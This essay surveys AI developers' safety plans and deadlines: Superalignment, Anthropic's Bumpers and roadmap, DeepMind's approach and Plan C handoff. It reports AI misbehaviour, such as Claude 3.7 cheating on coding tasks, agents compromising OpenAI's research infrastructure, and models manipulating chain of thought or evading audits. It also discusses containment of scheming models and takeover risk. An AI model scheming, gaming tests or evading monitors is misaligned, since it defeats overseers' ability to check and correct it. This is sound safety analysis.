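Magma tries to train its AI to be honest, to let humans alter it or shut it down, and to explain its work. If someone asks for a better solar panel, the AI should teach the engineers the principles rather than give a factory instructions that nobody understands. It is hard to check whether the training worked, because supervisors who punish every lie they catch may only be teaching the AI to lie when they won't notice. Karnofsky suggests partial remedies, such as having AI systems criticise one another's reasoning,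 but he knew of no method that clearly produces the properties Magma wants. If Magma still finds a major threat of misalignment, he wants it to use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere.

Ten months later, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a new team would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, and it promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

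OpenAI's team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Before trusting that researcher, the team needed a way to train AI on tasks too difficult for humans to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging. It also needed automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. A footnote added that, to count as a success, the solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety community.

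The programme lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

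According to one of the sources, nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without breaking its promise.

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024). It was his own view and committed Anthropic to nothing. Bowman thought transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could replace humans in any job that people can do remotely, would probably arrive within the decade if it was possible at all. But he tied his goals to capability instead of dates, in three chapters:

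- In the first chapter, the strongest models fall short of transformative AI, and the company prepares.
- In the second, transformative AI does much of the safety research, in ways that humans can still loosely follow.
- In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems is unlikely to recover from a major error.

Most of the work for humans falls in Bowman's first chapter. His first goal there, and perhaps his top priority, is to stay close to the frontier of AI, because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. This goal is awkward because a company that pursues it adds to the competition that leaves everyone short of time. Next, the company has to align early transformative AI well, though not perfectly, and surround it with safeguards in case the alignment fails. Developers can use techniques such as monitoring, restricted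 access and adversarial testing to contain a model they don't trust.

Bowman also wants the company to be able to prove all this to others, mainly through *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in given circumstances. He advises keeping a few drafts on hand and using them to decide which research to do. Anthropic ranks the protections a model needs by AI Safety Level, or ASL, and Bowman wants the tests for ASL-4 ready by the time a model reaches ASL-3, because the stronger protections could take a long time to put in place. If the company can't show that its safeguards deal with a risk, it pauses deployment, further scaling or both.

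Security may be the weakest part of this schedule. Bowman expects early transformative AI to need protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Yet he expects such AI to speed up research dramatically, and that is when a powerful state would most want to steal it. He describes the ASL-4 standard as roughly the most that Anthropic could manage without seriously disrupting its own work.

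### Plans for short timelines in 2025

Hobbhahn thought the lists by Karnofsky and Bowman were useful but fell far short of what the stakes required. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he therefore assumed that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs before 2027 and that developers would have only somewhat better versions of the tools they already had. He also assumed no major treaty and no fundamental change in how AI works. A plan that succeeds on these assumptions will also succeed if researchers do make breakthroughs, but it may neglect slow research that could prove useful if AI takes longer to arrive.

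He sorted the work into two layers. He thought that any plan without the first would very likely end in catastrophe, and that the second would reduce the risk substantially but could wait if resources ran short. He compared a plan with only the first layer to a car with brakes but no seatbelts or airbags.

The main defence in the first layer depends on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act. If it is readable and reflects the model's real reasons, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. If it isn't, he would rely mainly on containment designed for a model that may be scheming. In either case, the other defence serves as a backup. To keep the reasoning readable, he would accept double the running cost for ordinary uses and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.

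By September 2026 OpenAI was moving towards the second branch. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that the company was progressively losing the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring (described in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Advanced models could manipulate their written reasoning, and some could complete complex tasks without writing any. A developer following Hobbhahn's plan would then shift its main defence to containment, but it could not tell from the plan whether that defence was good enough, because Hobbhahn set no limit on acceptable risk. He wrote that a better version of the plan should include one.

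Google DeepMind thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 but was highly uncertain, so in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* it proposed an "anytime" plan, mostly measures that engineers can quickly add to current training methods. Dates matter only indirectly, in that the company can use forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous capability to decide when to start preparing the safeguards.

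The first of the plan's two tracks deals with people who misuse AI. The company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm and, if so, restricts access to the model and protects its weights. Its testers then try to get past these safeguards and cause a harmless imitation of the harm. If they succeed, the safeguards need to be stronger.

The second track deals with misaligned AI. Humans may be unable to judge the work of an AI more capable than they are, much as most people can't judge a move by a champion Go program. So the company uses AI to help judge, for example by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. It trains the model on those judgements and searches for unusual situations in which the model might still misbehave. It also contains the model in case the training fails, and tests all these defences.

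A safety case would show that the work is good enough, but the kind of case has to change as AI improves. A developer can argue that a weak model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind expected that argument to stop working soon. The developer would then have to show that it would catch a harmful act in time, or that training had given the model the right goals. The strongest argument would rest on understanding the finished model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe, and Google DeepMind said it was far from that. A developer can therefore complete a step for one model and have to start it again for the next.

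The company called its approach "a roadmap rather than a solution". The approach left out novel risks from superintelligence, and the company recommended that others also fund slower research that might provide stronger guarantees. Unlike OpenAI, it regarded automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main goal.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan for working without a good theory of alignment. Anthropic thought AI might automate much of AI research within a couple of years, too soon for researchers to learn how to predict whether an attempt at alignment would succeed. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Under the plan, a developer trains a model by ordinary methods and audits it several times along the way, using many different techniques. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks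 for the cause, returns to a point in training before the problem arose, and tries again with a correction. When the audits find no more warning signs, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, the developer starts the process again.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. While training Claude 3.7, it found the model cheating on coding tasks to get a better score and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

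How far anyone should trust a model that passes depends on how hard alignment is, as well as on the quality of the audits. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of producing an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that a misaligned model slips through with probability e. Then the share of passing models that are misaligned is

(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

Suppose the audits catch 99% of misaligned models, so e is 0.01. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned, and the developer needs two attempts on average. If 5% of attempts produce an aligned model, about 16% of the models that pass are misaligned, and the developer needs about 17 attempts. A long series of failed audits is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

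The real situation could be worse, because this calculation assumes the audits stay equally good. Anthropic warns that repeated retraining against the same tests may select for models that can evade them. It thinks a developer with a full set of excellent and varied audits might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but even a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three audits.

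If the attempts keep failing in the same way, Anthropic says to change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment looks intractable. This stopping condition is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how many failures are enough or what the new plan would be, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to try once more. Anthropic designed the method for AI about as capable as a human expert, and expects the method's assumptions to start failing for AI that is much better than humans at reasoning. It hopes automated researchers will have found a better method by then.

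### Deadlines in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, took effect in February and included a new kind of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. This is a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic hopes that the dates will push its departments to work together and that other developers will publish lists of their own. These are the goals that it has completed or retired, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*:

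| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write a report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Finish the first stage of both security projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | Moved the May date to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" both |
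| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It took one or two days, while the humans had taken weeks or months.

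The data goal is harder to grade because its summary and detailed text differ. Anthropic promises some customers that it will keep no record of how they use its models, which makes misuse harder to detect. It promised to write a report on this problem, then either publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report early and announced on 5 May that it wouldn't set a new goal. This kept the promise in the detailed text, but in the summary above it Anthropic had described setting new goals based on the report. Anthropic also said that it had begun a major project on data retention and didn't need a public deadline to make progress on it.

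Anthropic's remaining schedule looks tight against its own forecast. The company thinks that as soon as early 2027 its AI could plausibly automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons and AI itself. It expected to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a general hardening of its systems against theft and sabotage, isn't due until 1 July 2027, some months after such AI could arrive.

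The roadmap is weaker still on alignment. Anthropic removed its only dated alignment goal when it retired the goal about Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and principles it wants its AI to have. It has kept only a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic also plans, by 1 January 2027, to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI, which may help to catch a scheming model. Even so, a company that expects automated researchers within months should be able to say by what date it will know whether to trust them.

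OpenAI's best-known dates are for building capabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The second date is about eight months after the deadline in OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan, under which an automated researcher would have helped solve alignment by mid-2027. OpenAI still hopes to use its automated researcher for alignment research.

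On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. By its definition, an intern can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its AI agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them.

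These figures show that researchers use the agents heavily, but they measure effort, not results. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since an intern needs supervision, but it suggests that multi-day tasks still require a lot of human help. OpenAI kept its March 2028 date for the automated researcher and admitted that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

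### What makes a developer stop?

The plans now range from those based on fixed dates to those based only on capability levels. But most are vague about stopping, and most leave the checking largely to the developer.

| Plan | Starting forecast | What the steps depend on | When to stop or change course | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearcast (2022) | Transformative AI possible within a year | The time before a rival deploys it | Major threat of misalignment: argue for a general slowdown | The company, helped by AI systems |
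| Superalignment (2023) | Superintelligence possible this decade | A date, mid-2027 | Low confidence in the solution: plan accordingly | The research community |
| Checklist (2024) | Transformative AI probably this decade | Capability | Safeguards not demonstrably adequate: pause | The company, with evidence for outsiders |
| Hobbhahn's layers (2025) | AI replaces a top researcher in 2027 | Capability, with expected years | None, since he assumes a delay of three months at most | Outsiders review the published plan |
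| Google DeepMind (2025) | Powerful AI plausible by 2030 | Capability | Safeguards fail a test: strengthen them | Separate internal testers or outside partners |
| Bumpers (2025) | Automated AI research within a couple of years | Warning signs in audits | Repeated similar failures: change plans | The company's auditors and testers |
| Anthropic's roadmap (2026) | Automated research plausible by early 2027 | Mostly dates | None in the roadmap | Anthropic, whose staff and board see the full text |
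| OpenAI's research goals (2025–26) | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Dates for capabilities | Unacceptable safety risk: slow down or stop | OpenAI |

OpenAI has shown what stopping can look like in practice. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a system it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on the newest models it meant to release, for two weeks, while it strengthened its defences. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

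Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved to other models, where increased use made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed. OpenAI, which published these numbers, concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with the computing power that a restriction frees. A rule that stops work on one dangerous model may do very little to slow the company down, but it may still be worthwhile because it gives people time to secure that model.

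### Who can move a deadline?

The obvious objection to these schedules is that companies write and revise them, and also decide whether they have met them. After OpenAI's September announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic calls the items in its roadmap public goals instead of commitments. More broadly, he objected that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

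Anthropic has given a reason for each change. It delayed the first stage of one security project, a trial of working under extreme security, so that the same people could speed up the general hardening of its systems. That is sensible if attackers usually enter through the weakest point. When it later declared the project broadly achieved, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also conceded that it had attacked its own arguments for alignment less extensively than it had intended, which the results of the data checks do not justify.

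Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out. This is the right standard, but outsiders would struggle to apply it. A company that fails to finish something can nearly always say it prioritized other work, and both descriptions may be true. Anthropic's staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company are better placed to judge because they can read the unredacted roadmap, but they are all part of the company's own structure.

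Still, a developer that never revised its plan would be worse. Forecasts of automated research moved by more than a year during 2026, and a company that kept its February priorities until December would be ignoring most of what it had learned. It matters more whether outsiders can see the revisions. Anthropic keeps the old wording of each goal online beside a dated explanation of what changed, which is how outsiders can know that the alignment goal fell short. OpenAI provided no such record for its promise of 20%, and the public learned from departing staff and anonymous sources that it had not kept the promise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's report of August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, since the company was revealing alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

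In 2024, Bowman proposed a good test for a company's safety policy, which he called the LeCun Test after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A policy passes if another developer could adopt it, put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, and still either behave safely or fail in a way that everyone can see and hold it to account for. Anthropic's roadmap would pass only part of this test. Such a manager could retire the goals one after another, giving a plausible reason each time. Outsiders could see this in the public log, but they couldn't use the roadmap to make the manager stop.

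Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a standard, because no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Yet he thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular. Supporting slowdowns is compatible with this argument for speed if a developer can say when the defensive benefit of a new model outweighs its danger, but Pachocki does not say when that is.

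Anthropic is working on part of the same problem and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. Access will not be enough if the goals are vague. An auditor with every record at OpenAI in 2024 could have measured how much compute the Superalignment team received, but not whether the company was keeping its 20% compute promise, because nobody had decided what 20% meant.

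## How does the plan change with the time available for safety work?

A company that stops development at a dangerous level of capability can stay stopped only while it is ahead of its rivals, unless a government steps in. Hobbhahn assumed the pause would last three months at most, and most of the companies' own plans don't give a figure. Greenblatt wrote a different strategy for each amount of time. In 2026 he and Thomas Larsen worked out one of them in detail, Plan C, in which a single company uses its lead for safety work.

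### Five amounts of time

His plans run from the most political will to the least.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate internationally | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then hand off quickly |
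| D | Nobody, but a small team inside the company cares | Very little, with limited compute | Get safety research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Nobody | None | Build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. By those numbers, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by about 0.7 points. Yet he concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. That is reasonable if Plan A is unlikely and a few dozen people can change a company more easily than they can change two governments. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as saying that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it still seems worthwhile.

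Even 7% is low only by comparison. The speaker in *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* described a plan with a 10–20% chance of AI takeover, and later admitted losing sight of how terrible those odds are because arguing with far more pessimistic people had made the figure feel small.

*AI 2040* uses the same letters slightly differently. It has no Plan E and adds a Plan S, which is to shut down AI development. Mowshowitz describes its Plan B as fighting China, including sabotaging other countries' projects to gain time. He describes Plan D as a race to superintelligence and thinks the world is still mostly on that path.

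Under Plan D, the safety team can't decide when the company stops, so it needs methods that place almost no burden on the company. *Ten people on the inside*, from Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood Research, recommends developing such methods now. It also suggests that safety staff's priorities should depend on where they work. If several companies are equally advanced and some are reckless, safety staff at a reckless company should focus on preventing it from causing a catastrophe, because people at the other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

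### Plan C step by step

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their Plan C roadmap as a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*. They call it a very rough draft, and the AI Futures Project lists it under "Speculative Analysis". Still, it is the most detailed account of what a company with a short lead should do, and in what order.

The plan assumes that the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, a wider range than in Greenblatt's original scheme. It also assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards carrying on and would run a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning. The same plan would suit an American government that was willing to regulate its own companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, but not to sabotage Chinese projects.

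The first phase is preparation, and it has already begun. AI in this phase is too weak to directly pose a major existential risk or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI more than triples the labour going into AI research, or when it can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. A company may struggle to tell whether it has reached this point. Anthropic's staff reported a 12x speedup, which is far above the threshold, but Tadepalli derived a speedup of only 1.3x from OpenAI's survey.

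In the second phase, AI is capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger and useful enough to greatly speed up safety work. The company continues to build stronger models, but it contains them and uses them, most importantly for safety research.

AI could also help the company gain time, for example by helping to design equipment for verifying an international agreement or by producing demonstrations that convince a government of the danger. If that succeeds, the company may be able to move from Plan C to Plan B or Plan A, where it would have years instead of months.

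The company also has to improve its AI's judgement on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as which alignment theory is sound or when it is safe to build a stronger model. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at coding, but weaker ones to improve this kind of judgement. AI could therefore become dangerous before it becomes wise enough to manage the danger. Replying to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project team agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

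In the third phase, the pause, the company stops raising its AI's general capabilities and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work. The fourth phase begins when the company hands off to the AI. People inside the company then no longer need an overall strategy, because the AI has taken over making one.

If the company catches its AI scheming at any stage, Greenblatt and Larsen say it should inform the public, keep records that sceptical outsiders can check, reconsider how it uses the AI, and use the evidence to argue for Plan A. They don't count on the argument working. They think a company should prepare for the possibility that it will repeatedly catch its models misbehaving and keep using them anyway.

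### Why pause at that level?

By default, the pause starts at Min-H, the roadmap's term for the lowest level of general ability at which AI could take over both AI research and safety research. The AI does not need to be trustworthy yet, because the purpose of the pause is to make it so.

The argument for waiting until this level is that a month of pausing is more useful when the company has better AI to help with safety. But more capable AI is also more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, which is the argument against waiting longer. Greenblatt gives his reasons at length in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* and adds that a weaker AI does less damage if someone steals or misuses it.

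He considers the objection that a smarter AI would finish the work sooner, and mostly dismisses it. AI at the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. If a task after handoff would take people 20 months, AI that works 20 times as fast would finish it in one month, and AI that works 500 times as fast would take about a day. The smarter AI saves less than a month, while the people preparing the handoff need several months in either case to understand and check what they have. If a smarter AI is needed after all, the first AI can study the question and build it.

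This reasoning assumes the company can safely contain its AI until it reaches the minimum level for handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it can, but they aren't sure. If they are wrong, the company will lose control of its AI before the AI is good enough to take over the safety work, and the steps of the plan will be in the wrong order.

The threshold is also hard to recognise. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI would be speeding up AI research at the threshold runs from 5 to 100 times, so research speed is nearly useless as a trigger. The company has to test directly whether its AI can do good safety research, and people find the quality of such research hard to judge.

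Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if containment looked likely to fail before the threshold, although even then they think that accepting some extra risk early may reduce the total risk by leaving more time to prepare the handoff. They would also stop earlier if the company's lead were large enough for two stops, which is unlikely under Plan C. They would slow down early if American companies were coordinating well but had such poor security that China was advancing mainly by copying their models and methods. China would then slow down too, so the American companies would lose almost none of their lead.

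In other cases they would go past the threshold without handing off:

- The company can contain smarter AI, and people can keep up with its research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt the second part, since they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck.
- The company has a method that reliably prevents scheming at higher levels, but it hasn't finished preparing the handoff.
- The company wants a different way out. It might use AI to copy human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI and wouldn't have to trust it. The roadmap's very tentative estimate is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after powerful AI arrives, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with months to spare.
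- The situation is desperate. Under Plan D, the company will train stronger models whatever the safety team wants, so the team may have to finish even basic preparations with the help of AI it would rather not have built.

### What the company hands over

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two kinds of handoff. People hand over *decisions* when AI makes the choices that matter, even if people remain formally in charge. The essay compares this to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but predicting whether the kingdom will go to war requires studying the vizier. People hand over *trust* when they could no longer stop the AI if it turned against them. In principle, a company could hand over decisions while guarding the AI closely enough to keep it from seizing power, but that is hard to imagine in practice.

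Under Plan C in the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt wants people to keep deciding long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and wants the AI to keep accepting correction from some human group or institution. The AI would decide the rest, including how to deal with threats from outside the company.

The first AI doesn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that if it is aligned, wise and competent enough, it will make the next one better in all three respects, and so on. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but says it is unclear how hard the starting point is to reach. In the meantime, the company can hand over some tasks and keep others. If the AI is trustworthy in everything except strategy, people can make the strategic choices until a later model can be trusted with them.

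After handoff, the AI will still have rivals, some of which may be building unsafe systems. Making each new generation safe takes extra time, so the company must not use up its whole lead before handoff. Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a modest lead, such as one month. The AI could also gain more time, for instance by negotiating with rivals.

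The roadmap describes four ways this might end well. If alignment takes few resources, the AI can give the method to every competitor. If it takes many, the AI can stay ahead of competitors, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Sabotage could extend to the company taking over the world, which many people would not consider a good outcome.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress would speed up at first and might slow again within a couple of weeks. AI that shared human values would find the pace as frightening as people did, and might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown. This is a hopeful guess, because a slowdown needs the agreement of rivals, and good negotiators can still fail if the other side thinks it is winning.

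### A budget for nine months

Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. Safety precautions in the second phase use up one month of that lead, so it has eight months left when it reaches the threshold. It has to divide those eight months between the pause and a reserve for the AI to use after handoff.

The following numbers are invented. With no pause at all, the AI has an 80% chance of being unfit to take over, and each month of pausing removes 15% of whatever risk remains. A fit AI with no reserve fails anyway 30% of the time, and each month of reserve cuts that risk to a third of what it was. One month of reserve therefore gives a fit AI a 90% chance, which is close to Greenblatt's guess. With p months of pause and r months of reserve, the chance that all goes well is

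(1 − 0.8 × 0.85^p) × (1 − 0.3 × (1/3)^r).

| Lead | Pause | Reserve | AI is fit to take over | Fit AI copes afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 | 0 | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| 9 months | 7 | 1 | 74% | 90% | 67% |
| 9 months | 6 | 2 | 70% | 97% | 68% |
| 9 months | 5 | 3 | 65% | 99% | 64% |
| 4 months | 3 | 0 | 51% | 70% | 36% |
| 4 months | 2 | 1 | 42% | 90% | 38% |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 | 32% | 97% | 31% |

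With a nine-month lead, the company does best to pause for six months and keep two months. Keeping one is nearly as good, but keeping none is a serious mistake.

Now suppose the lead turns out to be four months. The company may have been right about how advanced its rival was and still have overestimated the lead, because the rival takes nine months to catch up only if it progresses as fast as the leader did. If it copies published methods or has better AI to help, it may go faster, and at 2.25 times the speed it needs only four months.

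After a month of precautions, the company has three months left. Its best chance of success is 38%, which it gets by pausing for two of them and keeping the third. The shorter lead lowers its chance by 30 percentage points, while getting the split wrong by a month lowers it by at most 7. A company in this position should put more effort into gaining time than into dividing it perfectly.

It also matters when the company finds out how short its lead is. If it sticks to its six-month pause, the rival catches up halfway through, before any handoff. The company therefore has to keep checking how far ahead it is, which is difficult when rivals keep their best models secret.

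Greenblatt and Larsen would shorten the pause if rivals were getting closer, and lengthen it if the AI seemed to be scheming or the preparations were going slowly. All of these can happen at once, in which case the company has to rely on judgement. Greenblatt would hand off when the company's best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives. He warns that handing off at that point may be extremely risky if time is running out.

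A company short of time may end up worse off if it trains a stronger AI to do the remaining work faster, because the training uses up more of its lead and makes scheming more likely. It may then be tempted to do the same thing again. The formula also leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that a rival may have a setback or a government may intervene during the pause. Neither will help if the company has already handed power to a scheming AI.

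### Would any company do it?

Plan C is meant to make good use of too little time, and Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. I invented the figures in the four-month case, but it shows how a sensible company could follow such a plan and still probably fail.

They also expect companies to act much less reasonably, by scaling past the point where they should pause while putting off handoff because they want to keep people involved. In this forecast, the AI works faster and faster until nobody can follow what it is doing, and the company has then handed over control without deciding to. Greenblatt thinks companies are biased in this direction because handing over control sounds scarier than training a more powerful model. He would be glad if they slowed down to prepare the handoff properly, but thinks it would be bad to delay the preparations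 while capabilities kept rising.

A sceptic can deny that any chief executive would let a company use up its lead on safety work. A company that stops for six months risks its revenue and its position for a reduction in danger that it can't measure and that also benefits its rivals. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 fell far short of what Plan C requires.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about a slowdown, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). These commitments make it harder to argue that chief executives won't even consider slowing down. But a joint slowdown is a smaller sacrifice for them than Plan C, because companies that all slow down can keep their relative positions, whereas the leader in Plan C stops while the others continue.

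A more drastic option in the roadmap is "self immolation", in which the company would permanently stop increasing its AI's capabilities and let its rivals overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whichever company eventually hands off. Giving up its lead would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

The usual reply is that the rivals would be less careful and might not use the research. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may well be true, but they warn that it is a convenient belief for a leading company. They think a company is quite unlikely to choose to be overtaken, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. They also find it quite plausible that, in hindsight, people will see letting rivals overtake as the obviously right choice.

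Other critics object to handoff itself, however well a company prepares it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that most AI companies and their leaders have no better plan, even though they know people don't want AI to take charge. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that wiser AI will help work out the details. Mowshowitz has looked for alternatives and found them either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence in the first place, and no company can bring that about by using up its own lead.

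## What would an agreed international slowdown involve, and could it happen?

A company that slows down for safety can do so only for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, but governments acting together could give every developer years of extra time. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for doing this. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes it as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI so that each could take its time over safety without losing to the other.

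Kokotajlo's team doesn't expect Plan A to happen. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), he gives the team's odds for Plan A or something like it as 5–20%. Even if governments adopted it, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he recommends it because he thinks every other plan is worse.

### The deal

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the two governments reach a deal in 2029. They halt AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring. Companies then continue to build better AI under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The companies stop at that level, and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment until people are confident enough to go further. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

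The authors chose top-expert level because they think people can still contain such AI in guarded data centres, even if it isn't fully aligned, and because it is useful enough to transform the economy. They expect output to double about every year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors expect otherwise. The growth also helps to sustain the deal, since both countries have more to lose each year by breaking it.

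Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and can see what the other country's companies are doing. If it dislikes what it sees, it complains, bargains or threatens. Other countries with AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join over the first year or two, in a body the scenario calls the Consortium.

### How each side checks the other

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on the fact that advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence, so inspectors at the factories can follow every new chip to a licensed data centre.

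Existing chips are harder to trace than new ones, but most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move them to licensed sites, where each side's auditors could check that the monitoring equipment was working and that nobody had tampered with it.

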